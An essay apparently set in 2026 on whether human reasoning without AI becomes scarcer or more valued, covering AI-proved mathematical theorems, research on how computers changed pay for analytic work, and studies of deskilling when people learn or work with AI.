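Go is therefore a counterexample to the idea that people must lose a skill once a machine has surpassed them. But Go professionals still had to play without the machine, in public, for money and rank, so they had strong reasons to learn from it. An office worker who asks AI for a market analysis will rarely have to produce one alone the next day. The Go results provide a lot of evidence about what a motivated elite can learn from AI, but almost none about the rest of the population.

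### AI proofs in 2026

The mathematical breakthroughs came quickly. In May AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. According to press reports that Buckmaster cites, the work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours and cost millions of dollars. The prize for solving the problem is $1 million, so the prize is unlikely to have been the motive. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 research papers at once.

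On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old statement about how evenly the prime numbers are spread along the number line. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check each logical step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean confirmed within a day that the proof had passed their checks, and that other mathematicians ran it independently. The proof also established hundreds of results that had depended on the hypothesis being true. Yates calls it mathematics' "Move 37" moment, after a move by AlphaGo that astonished professional Go players.

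No human has read the whole proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Whoever found a proof used to understand why the theorem was true, but now a theorem can be proved without anyone understanding why.

This affects mathematicians' standing because they have long judged one another by theorems. *Illustration beyond Proof* (Stange and Harriss, 2026) begins its account of the year with a post by the mathematician Bryna Kra. According to the post's title, hard theorems identified deep thinkers because they were rare, until AI changed that. Like the job applicant's essay, a difficult proof may now show only that its author has access to a good model.

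In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) explains the change through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He writes that solving a problem used to bring other benefits, such as new techniques, trained students and better textbooks, so mathematicians could reward the solution and trust that the rest would follow. If AI optimises for solutions alone, solutions will no longer bring those benefits. Journals, priority rules, hiring and prizes all rest on the assumption that proofs are scarce, and Tao expects them to work badly when proofs are plentiful.

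He also describes a less obvious loss. In a proof written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma tends to mark the hard parts, so readers know where to slow down. AI writes easy and difficult steps equally smoothly, so readers lose the signs of effort that helped them learn and showed them that somebody had thought hard.

### How mathematicians have reacted

Organised objections began before the largest results. In June a group of researchers proposed rules to stop AI from overpowering people in mathematics (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists declared that AI companies harm the subject by treating open problems as benchmarks (posted by Tao, 2026, as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*).

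The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding the next day. Anyone in mathematical research from graduate students upwards can join, and members publicly promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They may also join an "AI-free caucus", whose members do not use AI models to find proofs, explore examples or pose research questions. The Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* list at one point had 808 names, 532 of them marked as caucus members. By 21 October the figures were 1,008 and 654, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). About two in three members were in the caucus both times.

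Of these cases, the square comes closest to being a badge for thinking without AI. It is visible but would be easy to fake, since nobody can check whether a member asked a chatbot for a lemma. Keeping the pledge means giving up a powerful tool, and a member who pledges dishonestly risks only exposure. The members also give reasons unrelated to prestige, such as protecting the subject from companies and affirming the value of human mathematics. Because they are volunteers who already objected to AI, the number of members is little evidence of whether other mathematicians admire them for pledging.

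Other proposals would change hiring and promotion to favor unaided work. According to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), a mathematician named Weinreich wants departments to reserve posts for people who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. *Math after AI* asks whether such a paper could cite a result that AI had helped to prove. If AI proofs become part of the standard literature, mathematicians who followed a strict rule against citing them would be cut off from much of their own subject.

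*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes nearly the reverse of Weinreich's rule. To judge a paper as a human contribution, Guo would subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go to choosing the problem, reformulating it or creating a concept. If a mathematician spent three years on a proof that AI could find in an afternoon, Weinreich would give extra recognition, while Guo would give the proof itself no credit, much as a hand-computed table of logarithms would get none now. For deliberate thinking to become a status signal, an attitude closer to Weinreich's would have to prevail.

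Most of the prominent suggestions reward understanding rather than abstaining from AI. Tao, as quoted by McBurnett, wants less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on explaining, refereeing and absorbing results. The mathematics video maker Grant Sanderson proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit comparable to what new proofs have earned (Sanderson (2026), *If math is more than proof*). Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, criticises the OpenAI papers as atrociously written and poor at crediting others, but urges colleagues to focus on what they control, which is how they hire, publish and train students.

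Some mathematicians question the concern with standing. András Juhász of Oxford admits he fears for his own job, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that many recent statements mix such fears with claims about the purpose of research. In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) suggest that if mathematicians are troubled because they tied the worth of their work to showing their own ability, the problem may be how they thought about the work.

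The institutions have moved more slowly than the essayists. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute accepts that Alpöge's announcement has enormous historic significance, but says that the principles behind the rules still concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Organisers are also surveying researchers on how FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, should change (Braverman, 2026, introduction to *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*).

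It is too early to know the lasting effect on credit or standing. The Riemann proof is two weeks old, the association is three months old, and universities hire and promote over years. The unsettled mood is also about more than status. The mathematician Steven Strogatz began to cry while discussing the September results with a reporter, and said afterwards that he could not fully explain why. In *Wimbledon, the U.S. Open, and the future of mathematics* (2026), a post he says he wrote with ChatGPT's help, he is thrilled that AI might let millions of people without specialised training make discoveries, but worries that something precious may disappear.

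### Whether mathematics could become like chess

Few people could do research mathematics long before AI, and there may be fewer if students stop learning how. Buckmaster sees visibility as the main difference between mathematics and chess, because people love to watch others play chess but nobody will tune in to see two Fields medallists race to prove a theorem. He thinks that human understanding keeps mathematics relevant, and that the race to be first to settle a famous problem is over.

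Some mathematical contests have enforced rules, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, where pupils sit in an exam hall without devices. The Olympiad has continued since AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in 2025. It has admirers, but it tests quick solutions to set problems, which is a small part of what researchers do. Doctoral examinations and seminars already test researchers in front of colleagues, who interrupt to ask why a step is true.

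De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand. Lean has settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the dispute is about what deserves honour. If their view prevails, admiration will go to whoever can eventually explain those 17 million lines, and that person may well use AI to do it. Mathematicians would still be honouring a rare human ability, but whether the person had used AI would matter less than the prediction assumes.

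## What computers did to the pay for analytic work, 1960 to 2022

After 1960, computers took over much of the calculating and record-keeping in offices. From about 1980 to 2000, the pay of American college graduates, who did much of the remaining analytic work, rose relative to other workers' pay. The gap then stopped growing, more than twenty years before chatbots arrived. Anyone who expects AI to make good reasoning more valuable needs to explain both why the gap grew and why it stopped growing.

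### Which tasks computers took over

In the 1990s, economists noticed that industries that bought computers also employed more graduates, but they could not explain why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane treated each job as a set of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do.

A routine task follows explicit rules that a programmer can write down, such as adding a column of figures or moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. Other tasks are non-routine because people can do them without being able to explain how. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but in 2003 nobody could turn either skill into a set of instructions.

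| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive tasks | Calculation, record-keeping, bank-teller service. Computers replace workers. | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual tasks | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace workers. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers change little. |

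The model behind this table is *Q* = (*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)<sup>1−β</sup> × *L*<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>, where *Q* is output, *L*<sub>R</sub> is routine labour, *C* is computing, *L*<sub>N</sub> is non-routine labour, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work. Routine labour and computing are added together because either can do the same work. No employer will pay a person more for routine work than a computer costs, so when computing gets cheaper, pay for routine work falls in the same proportion.

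Non-routine labour is outside the bracket, and its pay rises as computing gets cheaper. Firms buy more computing as its price falls, so non-routine workers have more calculation to draw on in each hour of work. For example, a lawyer who can search every past case writes a better brief. If β is one half, halving the price of computing halves the pay for a given amount of routine work and doubles the pay for non-routine work. Some routine workers then switch to non-routine work, depending on how good they would be at it.

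The model makes the gain look safer than it is. It assumes that firms can sell any amount of output at the same price, and that no machine can do non-routine work. It also implies that workers who move into non-routine work do not lower its pay, because firms buy more computers to go with them.

### How much of the demand for graduates this explains

To test the model, Autor, Levy and Murnane used a US government directory for which examiners had visited workplaces and scored more than 12,000 occupations. They measured analytic tasks by the level of mathematics a job required, and interactive tasks by how much directing and planning it involved. They matched these scores to data on the jobs Americans held, using a percentile scale on which the average for 1960 is 50.

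| Type of task | Average score, 1970 | Average score, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine manual | 46.2 | 41.3 |

Routine work was still growing in the 1960s. The industries that relied on it most in 1960 later adopted computers fastest, and those that adopted computers fastest moved furthest towards non-routine work. No such link appeared in the 1960s, before computers were common, which makes it less likely that these industries were already moving towards non-routine work.

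Work also changed within occupations. In 1976 the government's careers handbook described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 it listed training new staff and doing research on the internet among their duties. High-school graduates moved towards non-routine tasks too, so the change did not come only from firms hiring more people with degrees.

Jobs with more non-routine analytic and interactive tasks employ more graduates. Researchers used that relationship to estimate that task changes linked to computers explain about 60% of the growth in demand for graduates, relative to other workers, between 1970 and 1998. Changes within occupations accounted for nearly half of that effect. Movement of workers between occupations alone explains 20 to 25% of the growth in demand.

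The researchers present the calculation as illustrative. It assumes that firms never replace graduates with cheaper workers when graduates' pay rises, and that computers caused the task changes, although some firms may have bought computers because they were already reorganising. Equitable Growth's *New technologies, occupational tasks, and earnings inequality in the United States* describes a study in which new technologies account for only 17% of the growth in the pay gap between graduates and high-school graduates from 1960 to 2000. The 60% concerns demand and the 17% concerns pay, but the difference between them is still a reason not to rely on the 60%.

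### Job polarisation

Routine tasks were most common in the middle of the pay scale, among clerks and machine operators. Cleaning and caring for people paid less and were harder to automate. Economists therefore expected computers to cause job polarisation, in which high-paid and low-paid jobs grow while the middle shrinks.

Maarten Goos and Alan Manning found this pattern in Britain between the 1970s and the 1990s. David Autor and David Dorn found that the share of American working hours in service occupations, such as food service and cleaning, grew by 30% between 1980 and 2005, after decades of being flat or falling. Goos, Manning and Anna Salomons found that in sixteen western European countries, the share of employment in middle-paid occupations fell by about nine percentage points from 1993 to 2010, while the share in high-paid occupations rose by nearly six points and the share in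 low-paid ones by nearly four.

The main criticism is that an occupation's average pay is a poor guide to what any one worker in it earns. Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn sorted American workers by their own hourly wage, adjusted for inflation. Since 1973, the share earning middling wages had shrunk, the share earning low wages had shrunk slightly, and the share earning high wages had grown. They concluded that most of the apparent early growth in low-paid occupations came from changes in job classification. Their findings cast doubt on the idea that computers pushed Americans into worse-paid work.

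Wages rose sharply in some routine occupations, although they should have fallen if computers reduced the need for routine workers. A worked example shows how that can happen.

### The analyst and the computer

Suppose a city has 100 analysts. Each case takes six hours of calculating and two of judging, so an analyst finishes one case in an eight-hour day, and clients pay $400 per case. A computer then takes over the calculating at almost no cost. Each analyst now spends the whole day judging and finishes four cases.

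An analyst who handles four cases a day brings in more than before only if each case sells for over $100. If the same 100 analysts stay and nobody joins them, their pay rises only if clients spend more on cases than the previous total of $40,000 a day.

| Situation | Cases a day | Price per case | Analysts | Pay per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the computer | 100 | $400 | 100 | $400 |
| Few can judge, demand grows | 400 | $200 | 100 | $800 |
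| Many can judge, demand grows | 600 | $75 | 150 | $300 |
| Demand does not grow | 100 | $75 | 25 | $300 |

In the second row, judging is a rare skill. The price of a case falls from $400 to $200, clients who could not afford one before now buy, and the analysts' pay doubles.

In the third row, the calculating had kept other people out because it took years to learn. Many people who earn $300 a day elsewhere can do the judging, and they become analysts until analysts' pay falls to $300. There are then more analysts than before, and each earns a quarter less.

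In the last row, clients want 100 cases a day at any price, as they might if the law required one audit per company per year. Twenty-five analysts can now do all the work, so all 100 undercut one another until 75 leave for jobs that pay $300. Employment and pay both fall, as they did for hand-loom weavers, even though judging is as rare a skill as before.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares American accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Both did a lot of routine work in 1980, but the two occupations then changed in opposite ways.

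| | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

When software took over simple bookkeeping, accounting clerks were left to resolve discrepancies, which fewer people could do. Inventory clerks lost their pricing and record-keeping tasks and were left with counting and stacking, which almost anyone could do. Across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson found that pay rose where automation removed the simpler tasks and fell where it removed the expert ones, while employment moved in the opposite direction. They judge how expert a task is by how specialised the words in its description are, which is a rough measure but does predict which occupations pay more. They also concede that the number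 of accounting clerks may have fallen because employers needed only so much accounting, as in the last row of the analysts' table.

Now suppose a machine learns to judge cases as well as a person does, and completes each one for $20. A client who cares only about the answer will pay a person no more than $20 a case, or $80 for a day's four cases. Nobody will stay for that when other jobs pay $300 a day. In the 2003 model, non-routine labour would then be interchangeable with computers, as routine labour already is, and the price of computing would set the pay for both.

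Some analysts could still make a living. If a person has to check the machine's work and each check takes fifteen minutes, one analyst can handle 32 cases a day, and pay depends on how many people can do the checking and how many cases clients want. Other clients may prefer a human judgement. An analyst who still judges four cases a day needs $75 for each to earn $300, so these clients would have to pay at least $55 more per case than they would for a machine's judgement.

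### Signs of weaker demand after 2000

Beaudry, Green and Sand (2013), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argue that American demand for analytic work stopped rising in about 2000 and began to fall, while universities went on producing more graduates. Graduates took jobs that less educated people used to do. Those people moved into less skilled jobs in turn, and some left the labour force.

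Their explanation is that analytic work builds something that lasts. A retailer that computerises its ordering might need fifty analysts for five years to design the system, but only ten to maintain it afterwards. The other forty then need other work, even though the system is as useful as ever. On this view, the boom of the 1980s and 1990s came partly from building such systems, and demand for analytic work would have dropped once they were built, even if no machine had learned to do anything new.

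Demand also grew for people who work well with others. David Deming, in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of American employment between 1980 and 2012. Jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little social contact, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Jobs that needed both kinds of skill did best. Deming also compared two generations of young workers and found that social skills were rewarded more in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s.

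He thinks this is because people who get on well can divide work more efficiently, each doing what they do best, and computers are poor at that kind of coordination. The task scores for 1970 to 1998 fit his account, since interactive tasks grew considerably more than analytic ones. So employers increasingly rewarded thinkers who could also explain, negotiate and manage. Graham and Hédoin have in mind someone closer to the person who reasons superbly alone at a desk, and that sort of job was already in relative decline.

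The most familiar evidence is the college wage premium, the pay gap between workers with a college degree and those with only a high-school diploma. It rose from about 39% in 1980 to about 79% in 2000 (McKay 2025, *What happened to the college wage premium?*), then stayed between roughly 67% and 80% for two decades (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao 2025, *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*).

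The number of graduates grew throughout, even while the premium was rising, so supply alone cannot explain why the rise stopped. Bengali and colleagues fitted a standard model of supply and demand to data from 1961 to 2023 and found two changes in demand. Technology was increasing the demand for graduates more slowly, and employers found it easier to use high-school graduates in their place. I estimate from their figures that if the earlier trends had continued, the premium would have been around 120% in 2023 instead of a little over 70%.

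Job advertisements moved the same way. McKay reports that for every online posting that did not require a degree, there were 1.2 that did in 2010 and 0.6 in 2020. Bengali told her that the pattern long predates recent AI tools and that she would not attribute it to them.

The premium was flat but still large, with graduates earning about three-quarters more than high-school graduates throughout. It is only a rough guide to the value of reasoning, because many graduates do little analysis at work and a degree can signal ability as well as add to it. The premium can also rise because high-school graduates are doing badly. Among men, high-school graduates' real pay has mostly drifted down since 1980. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, notes that the real wages of workers without a degree fell after 1980 even though these workers were becoming relatively scarcer.

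Beaudry and colleagues argue that graduates and less-educated workers both moved into less skilled jobs. If so, pay could have weakened for both groups while the ratio between them stayed much the same. The flat graduate premium is therefore compatible with a fall in demand for analytic work, but it can't establish one.

### New technologies and new kinds of work

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, explain both the rise and the plateau of the college premium by the age of the technologies in use. Educated workers learn a new technology faster, but their advantage fades as firms standardise it and other people learn it. The premium therefore depends on how fast new technologies arrive.

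*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes research that traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job postings. The share of jobs associated with a technology that require a degree falls from 57% when the technology first appears to 34% eighty years later. Before 1970, 25 to 30 new technologies appeared each year. The rate peaked near 250 a year in the late 1980s and fell back to about 100 by the mid-2000s. In the researchers' model, that wave increases the college premium by 32% between 1980 and 2010, after which the premium levels off.

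The model also accounts for where and when the premium grew. New technologies reach big cities first, and younger workers learn them faster. Consistent with this, the premium rose mainly in cities and first among the young. These patterns support the model better than the overall trend does, because many other explanations also fit that trend.

The evidence on how technologies age is the weak point. The postings date from 2011 to 2023, so they compare old and new technologies in one period instead of following a single technology for eighty years. Perhaps technologies from the 1940s never needed many graduates. *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* (Tambe, 2026) uses job postings and résumés to compare the skills firms want with those workers have. It finds that the gap is wide when a technology is new, narrows, and then widens again, so a few specialists in an old technology may be hard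 to find too.

*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) examines individual workers' pay in new work, defined as job titles that the US Census Bureau has added to its list of occupations, such as artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and cybersecurity analyst in 2018. Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3% of workers had titles added after 1970. They earned about 1.8% more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium was nearly 4% for new titles linked to a technology and 1% for the others.

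The premium was also larger for newer titles. It was almost 5% for those added between 2000 and 2018, under 2% for those from the previous two decades, and slightly negative for those from the 1970s. Autor, Chin and colleagues interpret the premium as pay for scarce expertise, which falls as more people acquire that expertise. They acknowledge that the newest jobs may be better-paid kinds of job, and that they cannot fully rule out that abler people choose new work. However, people who did new work in 1940 earned more in 1950 than others who had the same pay in 1940, which is evidence against the second explanation.

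Autor, Chin and colleagues add that expertise pays only when it is scarce and somebody needs it to produce something that sells. Shorthand no longer meets the second condition, and unaided reasoning could stop meeting it too.

### What carries over to machines that do analytic tasks

The prediction that computers would raise the pay of analytic workers depended on machines being unable to do analytic tasks. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane wrote that such tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", because programmers had to spell out every step. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI removes this requirement, since it learns from examples and nobody has to know the rules. AI can now do legal writing and medical diagnosis itself, though both were on the 2003 list of tasks where computers would help workers. Graduates' gains from computers are therefore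 weak evidence that they will gain from AI.

The reasoning about which tasks remain does carry over to AI. An analyst's pay depends on whether AI takes the easier or the harder part of the job, and the same task can be the easier part of one job and the harder part of another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor and the main skill of an editorial assistant. A machine that proofreads saves the professor time and lets less skilled people compete for the assistant's job. Drafting a market analysis may likewise be a chore for a senior analyst and the main skill of a junior one.

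The effect of computers on an occupation can also reverse. Inventory systems first took over most of the thinking in Amazon's warehouse work, and the number of jobs multiplied. Robots are now taking over the lifting, which may leave fewer jobs, and those may be more technical and better paid. An early rise or fall in analysts' pay might not last.

AI could also bring a new wave of technologies for educated people to learn first, as computers did in the 1980s. If Hassan and colleagues are right, that would raise the college premium again. But their mechanism requires graduates to learn new tools faster than other people, and AI that can explain how to use it to anyone who asks could shrink that advantage. New expertise also tends to benefit different people than those whose skills lost value, and few of the factory workers whom machines replaced, for example, became programmers.

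This history gives little reason to expect higher pay for thinking without a machine. The accounting clerks whose pay rose were using accounting software, and their employers paid them to resolve the problems that the software could not. A clerk who added the columns by hand would have been slower and no better paid. If analytic workers gain from AI in the same way, the gain will go to people whose judgement adds something to the machine's answer, most of whom will be using the machine.

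## Whether people lose analytic skill when AI does the work

If people who rely on AI lose the skill to check its answers, people who can check them will become as scarce as people who can think without AI. Researchers have tested doctors, pupils, programmers and paid volunteers after taking AI away from them. People who use AI while learning something new often learn less, but there is much less evidence that people lose skills they already had.

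### Deskilling and never-skilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work, which is a risk for an experienced accountant. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training, which is a risk for a student. Deskilling would make a skill rare sooner, since it could affect millions of working adults within a few years. Never-skilling would leave today's experts as they are and become obvious only as they retired.

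Harry Braverman, an American Marxist writer, made the classic case for deskilling in 1974. He argued that managers gained control by breaking work into fragments and separating planning from execution, so that workers lost their independence and their knowledge of the whole job. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) extends this concern to AI, arguing that as it takes over tasks, workers may lose the chance to exercise their abilities, even in jobs that survive. People often hand their thinking to a chatbot themselves, so the loss depends more on their own choices than in Braverman's account, where managers take the thinking away from workers.

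Cantarella and colleagues tested the idea with O\*NET, a US database of job requirements based on surveys of workers. They matched AI's scores on 383 benchmarks to the abilities, skills and kinds of knowledge in the database, and tracked the job requirements from 2011 to 2025. Within an occupation, the required level tended to rise for the capabilities in which AI had advanced most. But occupations more exposed to AI came to require a narrower range of capabilities. Jobs seem to be getting more specialised, which is only partly what Braverman would predict.

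These results concern what employers need. A manager whose job no longer calls for long reports may still be able to write one. Most offices also didn't have generative AI for most of those fifteen years. To find out whether people have lost an ability, researchers have to test them without AI.

### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel called polyps. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the procedure. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such software and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation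 or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

The estimated drop is six percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to 10.5. The study also had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

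| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, and neither group was significantly worse once it was turned off. The less experienced doctors kept almost none of their gain once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Without that adjustment, they seem to have kept part of it, mostly because the three who found the fewest polyps at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so they counted for less in the final average.

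Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the months when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling may therefore be temporary and fade when people work alone again, but most people who adopt AI don't plan to stop using it. The Norwegian trial may also have been too small to detect a modest loss. Of its six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

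Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found no decline in their ability to find polyps without it. Doctors who already found many polyps kept improving, while those who found few did not. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. Finding polyps also depends mostly on attention and a trained eye, so none of these studies provides much evidence about slow reasoning.

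### Learning with AI at hand

The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, because researchers have run randomised trials on it. In one, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had roughly 1,000 high-school pupils practise mathematics, some with GPT-4 and some without. The pupils with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice and then 17% worse in an exam without AI, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). The calculator studies of earlier decades found no such harm overall.

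Another group in the trial used a version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor. Their practice scores rose by 127%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*, and the design reduced the harm to exam results. The exam covered what pupils had been practising, so it measured how much they had learned from that practice, but not how much of the difference would remain a year later.

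*Faster Completion, Less Learning* also contains a much larger study of a commercial mathematics platform, covering millions of interactions over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The researchers did not assign students to use or avoid AI, but compared problems that AI solves easily with those it does not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. They concluded that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them. A general slump in motivation probably doesn't explain this pattern, since it should also affect supervised work and problems that are harder to automate.

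In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, Anthropic reports, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

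Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the programmer worked | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the code, then the programmer asked questions about it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| AI wrote all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
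| Began alone and gradually handed over the work | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to fix errors | 31 min | 24% |

The first three groups did about as well as people who had no AI, or better. But the 26 people were split among six patterns, so each score comes from about four people. They also chose their own way of working, so the programmers who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious to begin with.

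More than half of the 52 participants had been programming for at least seven years, but using AI still reduced how much they learned about a tool that was new to them. Experts in changing fields regularly have to learn new skills, so never-skilling is a risk throughout their careers.

A person can also fail to understand their own work. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one piece of code themselves and produce another with a chatbot, then planted errors in both. Participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and finished the search 20% faster. Those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task had the worst understanding.

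The AI in these experiments was less capable than what people use now, and it left participants more of the work. Oertel and colleagues describe a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website, some with a chatbot and some with a coding agent that does the whole job itself. The students with the agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code. The results from 2024 and 2025 may therefore overstate how much people learn when they use current AI.

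Few trials follow up with participants later. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Barcaui (2025) found a lasting disadvantage among undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework. That is better evidence about skill than a quiz taken minutes after the task, but it concerns material from one course, not the general ability to reason.

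### Giving up and giving in

Liu and colleagues studied skills that people had learned long before, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Two tested fractions and one tested reading comprehension. In the first, some participants did twelve fraction problems with a GPT-5 sidebar that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and set three more problems. People who had been using AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout.

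The researchers identified a reason that gap was too large. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by using AI. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment they screened people before AI became available, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

The harm was concentrated among people who asked AI for answers. They made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who worked alone. The groups did equally well on a test at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so how they used it may not explain the whole difference.

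Using a chatbot for a quarter of an hour probably made people try less hard, since it cannot have erased what they learned about fractions at school. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, against 11% for the others, although the difference was smaller and not significant in the second. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by skipping. Liu and colleagues think that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. In that case, the short-run effect would become lasting only if people kept avoiding effort long enough to get out of practice.

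The MIT essay study has had far more publicity than its size justifies. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. They were also less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in that last session. Weaker connectivity is to be expected while a machine composes the sentences, and it doesn't measure how well someone can write or reason. Only the last session bears on lasting skill, and it was too small to settle whether ChatGPT use weakens it.

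Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

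In three experiments with 1,372 people, participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their results, but their accuracy still depended on whether the chatbot was right.

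Shaw and Nave did not retest people without the chatbot, so their results concern only judgement with AI present. A participant who accepted a wrong answer may have been able to find the right one alone. Still, the experiments show how readily people stop using an ability they have, and deskilling would happen through years of not using it.

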